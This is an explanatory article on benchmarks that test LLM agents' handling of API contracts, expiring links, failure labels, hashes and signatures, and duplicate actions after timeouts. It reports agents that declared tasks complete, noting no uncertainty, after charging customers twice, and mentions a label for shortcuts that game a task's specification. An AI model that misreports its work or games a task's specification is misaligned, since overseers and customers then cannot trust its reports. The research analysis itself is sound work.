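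The paper's description of the runs suggests a simpler explanation, that the 4-billion-parameter model lacked persistence more than restraint. It wrote valid tool calls but gave up after one or two failed attempts, so every run ended before the server could check a contract. The runs therefore don't show whether the model could have copied a link or met a deadline. The larger model kept going, switched between tools and waited out scheduled maintenance.

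The all-or-nothing score would also exaggerate a gradual improvement. On a five-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time passes about 3% of runs, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time passes 59%. The main results table also lists the two models on different serving systems, the smaller on the researchers' own server and the larger on Hugging Face's, though an appendix says both ran locally. Running both on one system would rule out the serving system as a cause of the difference between them.

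The paper also concludes that models acquire this skill in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. It bases this on the fact that every base model (one without post-training) scored zero. But base models lack the format for tool calls, so they would have scored zero on any test that requires tool calls. According to the paper's appendix, they produced text that the grader could not use.

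The second pattern is that GPT-5 fell from 70.7% to 48.5% with version 5.1, then rose to 74.7% with 5.2. Citing an OpenAI announcement, Wang and colleagues say the three versions share one pretrained model and differ only in post-training. They argue that the 5.1 update weakened some "inhibitions", such as waiting before a retry and copying without paraphrasing. In the abstract, they attribute the decline to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

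The drop is large, but no experiment measured sycophancy. The paper also doesn't report how much reasoning effort each version used. That could matter a great deal, because raising it from minimal to high more than doubled GPT-5's pass rate on the ordinary multi-step tasks in *Gaia2*. If the versions ran with different settings, that difference could explain the scores without any change in character.

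The claim that GPT-5.1 mainly lost the ability to copy exactly also rests on few runs. GPT-5.1 passed 7 of 15 runs on the five copying tasks, compared with 12 for GPT-5. That was the steepest drop in any task group, but it accounts for only 5 of the 22 passes lost.

The paper's example of more capable models being worse at waiting is also unreliable. The text gives pass rates on a rate-limit task of 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-5, but the results table gives 0.33 for both, and three runs can't produce a rate of 0.80. The table does show GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failing every run, but Opus 4.6, the best model overall, passed every run.

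Scores differed widely between models, and a newer version could do worse than the one it replaced. A company that relies on signed links should therefore test each new version before switching to it. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5.1 did worse, and finding out would require runs with matched reasoning effort and serving software.

### What a matching hash proves

If the link on the ticket has the same SHA-256 hash as the link that the payment service issued, the two are identical byte for byte. The agent may still have saved the link too late, put it on the wrong ticket, or made an exact copy of the link for an old charge. The time condition and the checks on final state have to catch those errors.

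A hash also can't show who produced the data, since anyone can compute the SHA-256 hash of anything. If a message is sent with its own hash, an attacker can replace both. *ContractBench* avoids this problem because the server stores the expected hash where the agent can't change it.

To show who produced a message, the sender needs a secret. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) runs the message and a secret key through a hash function, and only someone with the key can compute the right code. The receiver needs the same key to check the code, so the receiver could also have produced it. A true digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with the public one. AWS offers both. Its SigV4 signing process uses an HMAC, whose output AWS calls a signature only "informally", and the SigV4a version uses a key pair.

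| Check | Needed to verify it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The expected hash, from a trusted source | The bytes are the same |
| HMAC | The shared secret key | Someone with the shared key produced the code for these bytes |
| Digital signature | The signer's public key | The holder of the private key signed these bytes |

None of these checks shows that the agent did the right task. For example, a payment service will sign a receipt even for a charge the agent should not have made.

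Signatures are more useful when the person reading a log doesn't trust whoever kept it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt containing hashes of the input and output. The agent's owner could then check what happened without relying on records from the agent or the company running it. HMAC receipts produced by that company's own software can't protect the owner against the company, because the company holds the key. Even with signed receipts, an agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. In an ordinary benchmark, the tester runs the simulated service and can trust its log, so signatures would add little.

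Hashes can also identify the exact version of a test. Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI evaluations, lists a version of *ContractBench* from Wang and colleagues, with instructions to download one commit, or saved version of the code, identified by a 40-digit hash. Git, the version-control system, computes that hash from the contents of the files and their history. If someone later changes a task or corrects the grader, the new version will have a different hash, so a reader can see that two sets of scores came from different tests. Hashes of this length use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed collisions (different inputs with the same hash), but it still detects accidental changes.

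Pinning the tasks doesn't guarantee that later runs will test the same model. The paper identifies GPT-4o by a dated name but GPT-5.1 only as "gpt-5.1", and outsiders can't hash the weights of either. Pinning also preserves mistakes, so if the released grader handles the moment of expiry differently from the definition, everyone who downloads that version will get the same discrepancy.

### Passing values by reference

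A practical objection to testing whether a model can copy a long link is that a well-designed harness would never require it to. The harness can store the link and give the model a short name for it, called a handle. In the $40 task, the payment tool would return something like "@link1, expires 12:01:40", the agent would post "@link1" to the ticket, and the harness would insert the full link. Most software passes long values this way, and people do much the same when they copy and paste.

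Wang and colleagues largely agree, and recommend handles as a remedy. In one of their examples, a link has a 256-character query string, but the tool accepts only 200 characters of input. An agent that passes the link directly sends a truncated copy and fails, while one that passes the handle "@HANDLE:url_1" succeeds.

An agent with a command line can often avoid writing out a link by saving the service's response in a variable or file and having a script send it on. Agents in *ContractBench* could run command-line tools such as curl and Python, so some of its copying tasks may measure whether the agent thinks of this method, which is arguably the more useful skill, rather than how accurately the model reproduces text.

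The objection is a strong argument against treating a low copying score as a permanent limit of the model, but a weaker one against the benchmark as a whole. Deadlines still matter, because a handle to an expired link is as useless as the link itself. The agent can also choose the handle for the wrong charge. And handles work only if every tool along the way understands them. If the agent has to type the link into an ordinary web form, the harness needs some way to insert the real value there, and a library may still decode the slash afterward.

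Wang and colleagues don't report running each model on the same tasks with and without handles, which would be an obvious next experiment. If the copying failures disappeared with handles, the easiest fix would be to change the harness, and the remaining failures would better measure how well the agent plans around deadlines. Until someone runs this experiment, testers should report whether the harness offered handles, because scores on copying tasks aren't comparable if only one of the agents had to write out the link.

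## Failure labels taken from API specifications

When a receipt link fails its hash check or arrives late, the failed check shows which condition the agent broke. *ContractBench* gives every run one label, such as `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE` or `RATE_LIMITED`, so a developer with hundreds of failed runs can count the causes with a program instead of reading transcripts to decide what went wrong. Wang and colleagues take most of the labels from published API standards. These categories are less arbitrary than ones invented for a benchmark, since engineers wrote most of the standards for real services before anyone tested language-model agents.

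### From a clause to a label

A tester turns a written rule into an automatic label in four steps.

1. Find a clause about how clients should use a service. For example, a response with code 429 may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before the next request.
2. Write a test that the simulated server can apply to each request. Here the server checks whether the request arrived before the wait was over, according to the simulated clock.
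3. When a request fails the test, add an event to the run's log with a label and a time.
4. After the run, reduce the events to one primary label. *ContractBench* gives each label a severity and keeps the most severe.

Suppose the ticket service in the $40 task limits how often clients may call it, and restarts a 40-second wait whenever a client retries too early. The agent has used up its allowed calls by looking through old tickets. Its receipt link is valid from 12:00:00 to 12:01:40.

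| Clock | What happens | Event in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:30 | The agent posts the link; the service returns 429 and a 40-second wait | `RATE_LIMITED` |
| 12:00:40 | The agent posts again, 30 seconds early; the wait restarts | `BACKOFF_VIOLATION` |
| 12:01:10 | The agent posts again, 10 seconds early; the wait restarts | `BACKOFF_VIOLATION` |
| 12:01:50 | The agent posts after the full wait, but the link has expired | `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE` |

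Expiry has the highest severity, so the run's label is `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE`. If the agent had obeyed the first 429, it would have posted the link at 12:01:10 with 30 seconds left before expiry.

The full set has 15 labels.

| Label | Group | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE` | Validity | OAuth bearer-token standard |
| `RATE_LIMITED` | Validity | HTTP code 429 |
| `SCHEDULED_UNAVAILABLE` | Validity | HTTP code 503 |
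| `VERSION_CONFLICT` | Validity | HTTP conditional requests |
| `WRONG_VALUE` | Integrity | The benchmark's own check |
| `MISSING_CONSTRAINT` | Integrity | OAuth 2.0, required fields |
| `MISSING_TOKEN` | Integrity | OAuth 2.0 |
| `MUTATED_TOKEN` | Integrity | Standard syntax of web addresses |
| `SIGNATURE_MISMATCH` | Integrity | HTTP message signatures; AWS |
| `WRONG_HASH` | Integrity | Hash and digest standards |
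| `BACKOFF_VIOLATION` | Integrity | HTTP Retry-After header |
| `COMPENSATION_FAILURE` | Integrity | A 1987 database paper on undoing earlier steps |
| `SHORTCUT_TAKEN` | Integrity | A 2020 DeepMind post on gaming a task's specification |
| `SUCCESS` | Meta | None |
| `OTHER` | Meta | None |

Wang and colleagues write that every label traces to a documented API rule. But in their own table, three of the 13 labels other than `SUCCESS` and the catch-all `OTHER` have no API specification behind them: `WRONG_VALUE`, `COMPENSATION_FAILURE` and `SHORTCUT_TAKEN`. This matters in practice because `WRONG_VALUE` was the most common label for GPT-5.1, with 21 of its 51 failed runs.

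### What the standards require

Most of the cited clauses concern the server's response more than the client's conduct, so turning them into offenses takes some interpretation.

A bearer token is a string that gives access to whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines one error code, `invalid_token`, for tokens that are expired, revoked, malformed or otherwise invalid. The server should respond with 401, and the client may get a new token and try again. The error code doesn't distinguish an expired token from a corrupted one. *ContractBench* can label them separately because its server has the issue time and the original hash. A tester who sees only a live service's responses may have to rely on an optional text description.

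Nottingham and Fielding explicitly leave open how a server that limits request rates counts requests and identifies the sender. A server may count requests for one resource or for the whole site, and it may drop connections without sending a 429 at all. The benchmark author must therefore choose how many requests trigger `RATE_LIMITED`. For the test to be fair, the agent needs to learn the limit from its instructions or from the response. The standard's sample response includes a limit of 50 requests per hour.

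`VERSION_CONFLICT` depends on an ETag, an identifier that a server attaches to one version of a record. To change the record, an agent can send the ETag back in an `If-Match` header, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that ETag. The IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, calls this a conditional request. It prevents what Nottingham and Fielding describe as a "lost update", such as when an agent reads a ticket, a colleague edits it, and the agent saves its old copy over the colleague's edit.

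If an agent omits the If-Match condition, many servers will accept its write even when it erases an edit made since the agent read the resource. A server can reject unconditional writes with status code 428, but support for that code is optional. Unless the simulated server requires a condition, an agent that sends If-Match can get a failure label while one that omits it and erases the edit gets none.

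*HTTP Semantics*, by Fielding and colleagues, is the basis for `BACKOFF_VIOLATION`. The Retry-After header indicates how long a client should wait, as either a number of seconds or a date, according to MDN's reference page *Retry-After*. With a 503, the header is only the server's estimate of how long the service will be unavailable, so an early retry may do no harm. If the header gives a date and the agent's command line shows the real time instead of the simulated time, the agent can follow the header correctly and still retry at the wrong simulated moment.

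*ContractBench* treats violations of several of these recommendations as failures. This is defensible in a test because real services can block clients that ignore a rate limit. But a failure label means that the agent broke the benchmark's version of the rule, which may be stricter than the published one.

### What a single label hides

*ContractBench*'s division of failures into validity (timing) and integrity (passing on values unchanged) is unreliable. Retrying too early is a timing error, and *ContractBench* puts its backoff task in the timing group, but it lists `BACKOFF_VIOLATION` under integrity. A failure on a timing task can therefore be counted as an integrity failure.

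The integrity group also includes missing fields, forbidden shortcuts and failures to undo an earlier step. None of these has to involve a copying error, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-5.1 mainly lost the ability to copy exactly. Wang and colleagues cite its 21 `WRONG_VALUE` runs and 4 `MUTATED_TOKEN` runs, but only `MUTATED_TOKEN` specifically means altered bytes. An agent could also send a wrong value because it misunderstood which value the service required.

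Keeping only the most severe event can mislead a developer. In the rate-limit example above, `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE` suggests that the agent was too slow, but it missed the deadline because it was too hasty. The paper also gives severities for only 8 of the 15 labels. `EXPIRED_BEFORE_USE` and `MUTATED_TOKEN` tie for the most severe, so the published rule doesn't determine which label a run gets if a link is both late and corrupted.

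The paper also doesn't make clear when a recovered error counts against the agent. Under its success criterion, any event other than harmless protocol steps triggers a failure label. Taken literally, this would fail an agent that received one 429 rate-limit error, waited as instructed and finished the job. Yet the paper praises agents that back off after rate limits, so the grading may be less strict than the written criterion.

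The `OTHER` label covers both rare rule violations and runs in which the agent never got far enough to break a rule. Every failure of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which stopped early, has this label.

Even a correct label shows only which rule the agent broke, not why. `MUTATED_TOKEN`, for example, doesn't show whether the model or the software around it altered the link. An agent can miss a deadline because it reasoned for too long, handled its links in the wrong order or waited for a service that was down.

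Most of this information is still in the server's log, so publishing the first violation and the count of each event alongside the primary label would take almost no extra work. In our example, readers would see that the trouble began with a rate limit and two early retries.

### Labels as feedback

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a label helps an agent succeed on a second attempt. They retried 42 of GPT-5.1's failed runs under three conditions: with no hint, with the correct label as a coaching note, and with a wrong label from the opposite group. The wrong label is a sensible control because any note might make a model more careful.

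| Hint | Runs passed, out of 42 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14.3% |
| Wrong label | 5 | 11.9% |
| Correct label | 8 | 19.0% |

The abstract reports a gain of 7.1 percentage points, or three runs, for correct labels over wrong ones. A developer deciding whether to add labels would compare correct labels with no hint, which gives a gain of 4.8 points, or two runs.

Differences this small could easily be chance. The breakdown by label shows that at least five retries had different outcomes under the two kinds of hint, four in favor of the correct label and one in favor of the wrong one. If the content of the hint made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time, as with five coin tosses.

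The paper nevertheless concludes that hints help with integrity failures but not with timing failures. For the 19 `WRONG_VALUE` failures, four retries passed with the correct label and three with no hint. For the nine expired links, two retries passed in each case. The paper also suggests that telling an agent it was rate-limited encourages more aggressive retries. This is plausible, but the only evidence is one failure, which the agent fixed when given the wrong label but not when given the correct one.

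A larger experiment found much stronger effects from a different kind of hint, a brief description of the fault. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested five models on 200 tasks. They introduced faults into the tools, such as renamed fields and timeouts, but left at least one way to reach the right answer. When a model failed, the description raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 points for ten more rounds without it. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

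The experiment had no wrong-hint condition, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the description's content. Still, the description beat the extra rounds by at least 24 points in every model, which is hard to explain as a general effect of being prompted to take care. One likely reason the result differs from *ContractBench* is that these hints described what was wrong with the tool, while a *ContractBench* label describes what the agent did wrong. An agent that learns a field's new name can use it at once, but one that learns its link expired still has to work out why it was late. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so testing both kinds of hint on the same failures would be a better comparison.

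### Categories from skills, faults and bug reports

A tester can also classify tasks by the skill they require. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) assigned one of seven skills to each of 467 tasks, ranging from single jobs to chains of 20 dependent jobs. They ran each of 19 models five times on every task. No model ever passed 18 of the chains, possibly because the instructions omit steps that the grader checks, so the last column below excludes them.

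| Skill | What the agent must do | Pass rate, all tasks | Pass rate without the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep | Carry information from one call to the next | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Schema repair | Correct a request that the service rejected | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Statefulness | Confirm that a change took effect | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Pagination | Read a list to its last page | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Error recovery | Wait and retry | 84.6% | 89.3% |
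| Authentication | Renew a token partway through | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Discovery | Choose among similar options | 76.1% | 80.5% |

Labels based on standards can miss failures in discovery, the hardest skill. An agent that reads from an outdated address may get a valid response containing the wrong number. A protocol check would not detect this error because the agent has broken no HTTP rule.

The weakness of this scheme is that it categorizes tasks rather than failures. A chain of 20 jobs counts under only one skill, and an agent can pass an error-recovery task without waiting after a 429 response, because the grader records whether the agent waits but doesn't require it.

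The three longest authentication chains, with 20 jobs each, show how misleading this can be. No model passed two of them, and the third had a pass rate of 17.9%. The published counts imply that in 77 of the third chain's 78 failed runs, the agent left the service's records in the correct state and failed only on the final answer. The low pass rate is therefore poor evidence of a weakness in renewing tokens. Delivering the answer isn't one of the seven skills, but it was the only thing wrong in 77% of failures across all 20-job chains that at least one model passed. Two chains accounted for nearly all of those cases.

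Testers can also classify runs by the faults they introduce. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses five faults: changed argument formats, rate limits, timeouts, authorization failures and misleading error messages. A written plan triggers each fault on a particular tool, on the *n*th call, for certain arguments, or at random from a fixed seed. The tester therefore knows what went wrong with the service without inferring it from the transcript.

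The benchmark has 6,800 tasks, but its published results come from three scripted programs that use no language model. Each program passed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks. All three passed about half the tasks with timeouts or changed formats and none of those with rate limits or authorization failures. The scripts may have been too simple for the tasks they always failed, or those tasks may have been impossible. Running a reference solution would show which.

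The results also show why recovery and success need separate measures. Adding a repair routine raised the recovery rate after timeouts from 0% to 50.2%, but it raised the success rate on those tasks only from 49.9% to 50.2%.

Zhou and colleagues took their categories largely from bug reports and reopened every cited report to check that it supported the category. Bug reports can reveal faults that no standard covers, and in two of these the agent broke no API rule. In one, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software froze. In the other, an agent built with LangChain, a popular software framework, could wait forever for a slow tool because the default settings had no time limit.

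A bug report shows that a failure happened at least once, but not how often. Developers probably report crashes more readily than silent errors, such as a receipt link saved to the wrong ticket.

Tian and colleagues sorted failed runs by the agent's behavior, using signals such as the number of calls it made after the first error. In 48.6% of failures, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. These categories suggest whether to work on an agent's persistence or its diagnosis, but they don't identify which rule the agent broke.

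### One run under five schemes

If each scheme classified the rate-limited run from the start of this section, the entries would be quite different.

| Scheme | Likely entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Link expired before use | The early retries that made it late |
| Wan and colleagues | Failed an error-recovery task | Which step went wrong |
| Sigdel and Baral | Failed under a rate-limit fault | How the agent responded to the fault |
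| Zhou and colleagues | Passed | The early retries and the expired link |
| Tian and colleagues | Kept calling tools without recovering | Which rule the agent broke |

The agent passes because Zhou and colleagues inject an error into the first tool call and grade only the agent's next turn. An agent that repeats the correct call gets full credit, even if it retries immediately. This grading is reasonable for testing whether agents give up after an error, but it can't show whether they respect a rate limit.

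A tester who controls the simulated service can combine several of these schemes, because the fault plan records what went wrong with the service and the request log records what the agent did next. A combined label such as "rate limit, two early retries, expired link" is almost as easy to count as a single label, and a developer can see from it that the agent needs to learn to wait.

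## Faults that hide whether an action took effect

An agent that receives a 429 can safely retry after the wait because the service refused the request. After a timeout, a retry may be unsafe because the agent doesn't know whether the request took effect. Suppose the agent in the $40 task requests the charge at 12:00:00 and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have charged the customer and the reply was lost. The request may still be in a queue and take effect later.

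A careful agent would list the customer's charges and retry only if the new one is missing. The table shows what happens if it checks at 12:00:30.

| What happened to the request | First response | Charges listed at 12:00:30 | Final number of charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Timeout | None, so the agent retries | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | Timeout | One, so the agent stops | 1 |
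| It is still on its way and succeeds at 12:01:30 | Timeout | None, so the agent retries | 2 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents Limbo, a benchmark built around faults that hide whether an action took effect. Its simulated clock lets a request take effect after the agent has moved on. Its effect ledger shows how many times each action took effect, even if the agent later undid it.

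### One response for several outcomes

Li calls two hidden outcomes *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* if the response is equally likely under both:

*P*(*o* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*)

Anything the agent reads must also be the same under both until the action's effect becomes visible. In the $40 example, all three outcomes produce the same timeout. If the agent then lists the charges, it can identify a lost reply, but it can't tell a request that never arrived from one still on its way until the charge goes through.

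The simulator produces these cases as follows.

1. It waits for a particular call, such as the second charge in a task.
2. If the service would reject the call anyway, the simulator returns the genuine error and waits for the next matching call.
3. Otherwise it applies the hidden outcome. It discards the request, changes the records at once, or schedules the change for later.
4. It returns the same message, byte for byte, and advances the clock by the same amount in every case.
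5. When the agent stops, the simulator completes any pending requests before grading.

If the responses leaked whether a request had succeeded, agents would behave differently after a success than after a failure. Li compared agents' first actions after the timeout in matched pairs of cases, one where the request had succeeded and one where it had failed. The actions agreed in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when an agent faced the same case twice, so there was no sign of a leak.

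### Six services and twelve faults

The services differ in two ways that matter after a timeout. Only some accept an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeats take effect only once, and some let the agent see the result of a change sooner than others.

| Service | Example of a change | Accepts a key? | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Charge a customer | Yes | A list that is always current |
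| Social media | Publish a post | On one of four platforms | Current lists on two platforms, a list up to 3 minutes behind on one, none on X |
| Tickets | Create a ticket or add a comment | No | A current list of tickets, or a search up to 2 minutes behind |
| Email | Send a message | No | A Sent folder up to 2 minutes behind |
| Database | Insert a row | No | A current query |
| Deployment | Release a new software version | No | A current list of releases |

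The $40 charge would be one of the safer actions in Limbo because the agent can send a key with it. Adding the receipt link to the ticket as a comment would be riskier.

Limbo has twelve fault modes. Eight leave the agent unsure what happened or give it a false impression, and four are ordinary errors that mean that nothing happened.

| What the agent sees | Hidden outcome | How to get exactly one effect |
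|---|---|---|
| Timeout or code 500 (two modes) | The action never ran | Check, then retry |
| Timeout or code 500 (two modes) | The action ran | Check, then stop |
| Timeout | The action runs 90 seconds after the request | Retry with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The action runs between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the request | Retry with the same key |
| Timeout on a batch | Only the first half ran | Check, then send the missing rows |
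| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it ran twice | Send a key with the first request |
| Temporary 503, 429, lasting outage, or 400 after a field changed its name (four modes) | The action never ran | Wait, report the outage or correct the field |

Three main faults can hide whether an action took effect. The agent may get a timeout even though the action ran, which we call a lost acknowledgement. The action may also run after the timeout (a late commit) or run twice after one request (redelivery).

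### Grading from the ledger

For each required effect, the grader counts how many times it occurred during the run (*x*) and how many of those occurrences were still in place at the end (*ℓ*). A run is a task success if every *ℓ* is at least the required number and the agent damaged no unrelated records. A task success is also an exactly-once success if no *x* exceeds the required number.

| Run of the $40 task | *x* | *ℓ* | Task success | Exactly-once success |
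|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charge | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two charges, one refunded | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Two charges, neither refunded | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| No charge | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Li counts the refunded charge as a duplicate because the customer had still paid twice until the refund. A strict comparison of final states might catch the duplicate, since the billing service keeps refunded charges on its list. But if an agent publishes an announcement twice and deletes one copy, only the ledger shows that readers may have seen both.

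Looser graders can miss duplicates that are still in place. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes an AppWorld task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned code 500. In one attempt, the agent retried without checking and paid that coworker twice. AppWorld's tests passed the run because they didn't count the payments. Abrich found the same gap in the work-dinner task.

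### Why checking first isn't enough

Li proves two propositions about recovering from a timeout. The first concerns an action that has no key and takes effect every time the service receives it. Li compares two cases to prove that no policy based only on reading and waiting can guarantee that such an action takes effect exactly once if delays have no known limit.

1. Suppose the original request never arrived. To complete the task, the agent must send it again, and it does so within some time *T* of the timeout.
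2. Now suppose the original request is still on its way and takes effect after a delay *δ*. Let *δ* be longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is how far the service's lists lag behind its records.
3. Up to the moment of the retry, everything the agent sees is the same in both cases, so it retries in the second case too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, and the customer pays twice.

However long the agent waits before retrying, the delay could be longer. If the delay has a known maximum *Δ*, the agent can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then check, but few APIs document such a maximum. An agent that never retries can't cause a duplicate this way, but it leaves the customer uncharged if the request never arrived. The proof doesn't apply if the agent can ask someone who can inspect the provider's internal records, because that person has information the agent can't read.

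The second proposition is that reusing a key solves the problem. Suppose the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original result for any repeat, resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, and eventually replies. An agent that keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement will then cause exactly one effect. There can't be two effects because every copy has the same key, and an acknowledgement means there was at least one.

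The service has to reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a weaker design that checks only for completed requests with the same key. In that design, a retry can finish while the original is pending, and the original then takes effect without another check. AWS recommends a database write that succeeds only if the key isn't there yet, so two simultaneous retries can't both create a record. AWS also lets old keys expire, so a very late retry may have no protection.

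The client has to reuse the key when it retries, which ordinary software sometimes fails to do. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) found that the client of a storage system called Bodega gave each retry a new identifier. The server therefore treated the retry as a separate write, which could overwrite a newer value from another client.

A tool described as idempotent doesn't necessarily offer this protection. Setting a ticket's note to a particular link is idempotent because doing it twice in a row has the same result as doing it once. But if the first attempt stalls, a retry succeeds, and the agent then replaces the link, the stalled attempt can still go through and restore the old link. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) gives this kind of case as a reason not to treat a tool's "idempotent" label as proof that retries are safe.

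### What the agents did

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers. Most episodes used a minimal harness that allowed up to 40 tool calls, and some used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The tasks came from twelve templates, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. The hidden outcome depended only on the task, the affected action and the type of fault, so every model faced the same situations.

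The table gives the share of runs in the main experiment that had a duplicate. The frontier group consists of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the group figures because a usage quota kept it from finishing all its runs.

| Hidden fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
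|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Code 500 after the action ran | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% each |

Frontier models did well after a lost acknowledgement because they usually checked before retrying. Lia and Dipta found a similar pattern on a different benchmark. When the first attempt at a required action returned an ambiguous 500 error, Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate barely changed (96.6% to 96.2%), while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 58.6% to 38.3%.

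The same habit failed with late commits. Agents retried within a minute in 297 of those runs, and 69% of these retries produced a duplicate. In another 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and every retry produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved lists that lag. For example, an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear in the Sent folder until two minutes later, 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that waits the documented two minutes after the error can still find nothing.

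After hidden faults that produced an error, frontier models duplicated a smaller share of the actions they couldn't check (13%) than of the keyless actions they could check against a current list (28%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who always answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. A real operator might be slower or less well informed.

With late commits, the duplicate rate still varied by model. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 72%, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only twelve templates. In one published trace, Astra asked the operator about a post that had timed out instead of publishing it again. So a model can often avoid a duplicate after a late commit, but it can't do that and also finish the job without outside help.

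With redelivery, the agent sees only an ordinary success, so caution afterward can't help. All six frontier models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. This rate seems to depend more on how many of Limbo's actions lack protection against repeats than on the models. The same agents would have a higher rate on a benchmark with more such actions.

In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. These figures are an imperfect measure of honesty because Li's published rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery, and after a redelivery the agent had no evidence of a problem. Still, a person reading the agent's report would usually have no reason to look for a second charge.

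These rates may also be lower than in ordinary use, because each task told the agent to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that checking could resolve and from 58% to 71% on late commits, but hardly changed on redelivery.

### Waiting for a late charge

Li also tested whether software around the agent could solve the problem by waiting. When an agent tried to repeat a request that had timed out, the software held the retry until a fixed time after the original request, allowed for any lag in the service's lists, and then checked for signs of the original. It sent the retry only if it found none.

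One version of the test used the fixed 90-second delay. The other drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours from a distribution with a median of about nine minutes, though half of the delays drawn were five minutes or less. Percentages are exactly-once success rates, and times are average simulated minutes per run.

| Policy | 90-second delay | Time | Variable delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
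| No added waiting | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every action, no added waiting | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

When the delay was short and known, waiting two minutes worked better than offering keys, because agents sometimes failed to use the keys properly. When the delay varied, even waiting an hour wasn't enough.

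The variable delays never exceeded two hours, so a policy that waited slightly longer should have caught every late request. The experiment therefore shows how long a policy may need to wait. The claim that no wait is long enough comes from the proof and applies only when delays have no known limit.

### Offering a key on every action

In a separate experiment with four models, Li changed the APIs so that every action that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, with no instruction beyond the description in the tool documentation.

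The remaining late-commit duplicates fit the second proposition. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Duplicates did occur in 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and in both retries where the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness could prevent agents from changing the key by fixing one key for each intended action.

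The choice among the three production harnesses made little difference. With the APIs unchanged, their duplicate rates were 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal harness. But Li limited them all to the same tools and opening instructions, which removed some differences that users would see. Retry settings mattered much more. When the software automatically repeated failed requests without telling the model, as many standard client libraries do, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

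Adding a check before each retry mainly helped weaker models. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) used such a wrapper around Gemini Flash-Lite to cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. Their baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking, which left a lot of room for improvement. Li's version hardly changed the results of frontier models, which already checked. A more elaborate guard raised GPT-6 Sol's late-commit duplicates from 50% to 71%. This guard told the model that retries would be verified, and the model then asked the human operator less often.

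### What a fault score measures

A timeout can test whether a model checks its work, or it can hide a fault that only the API's design can reliably prevent. A single duplicate rate mixes the two. On faults that a check could resolve, Li found that differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the API's design for 30%. On late commits and redelivery, models accounted for 8% and the design for 81%. When Li pooled all the faults, the models' share was only 9%, which obscures how much the choice of model matters when a check can help. Li added this split after completing the original plan, so it is exploratory, but the first proposition gives a good reason to expect the difference.

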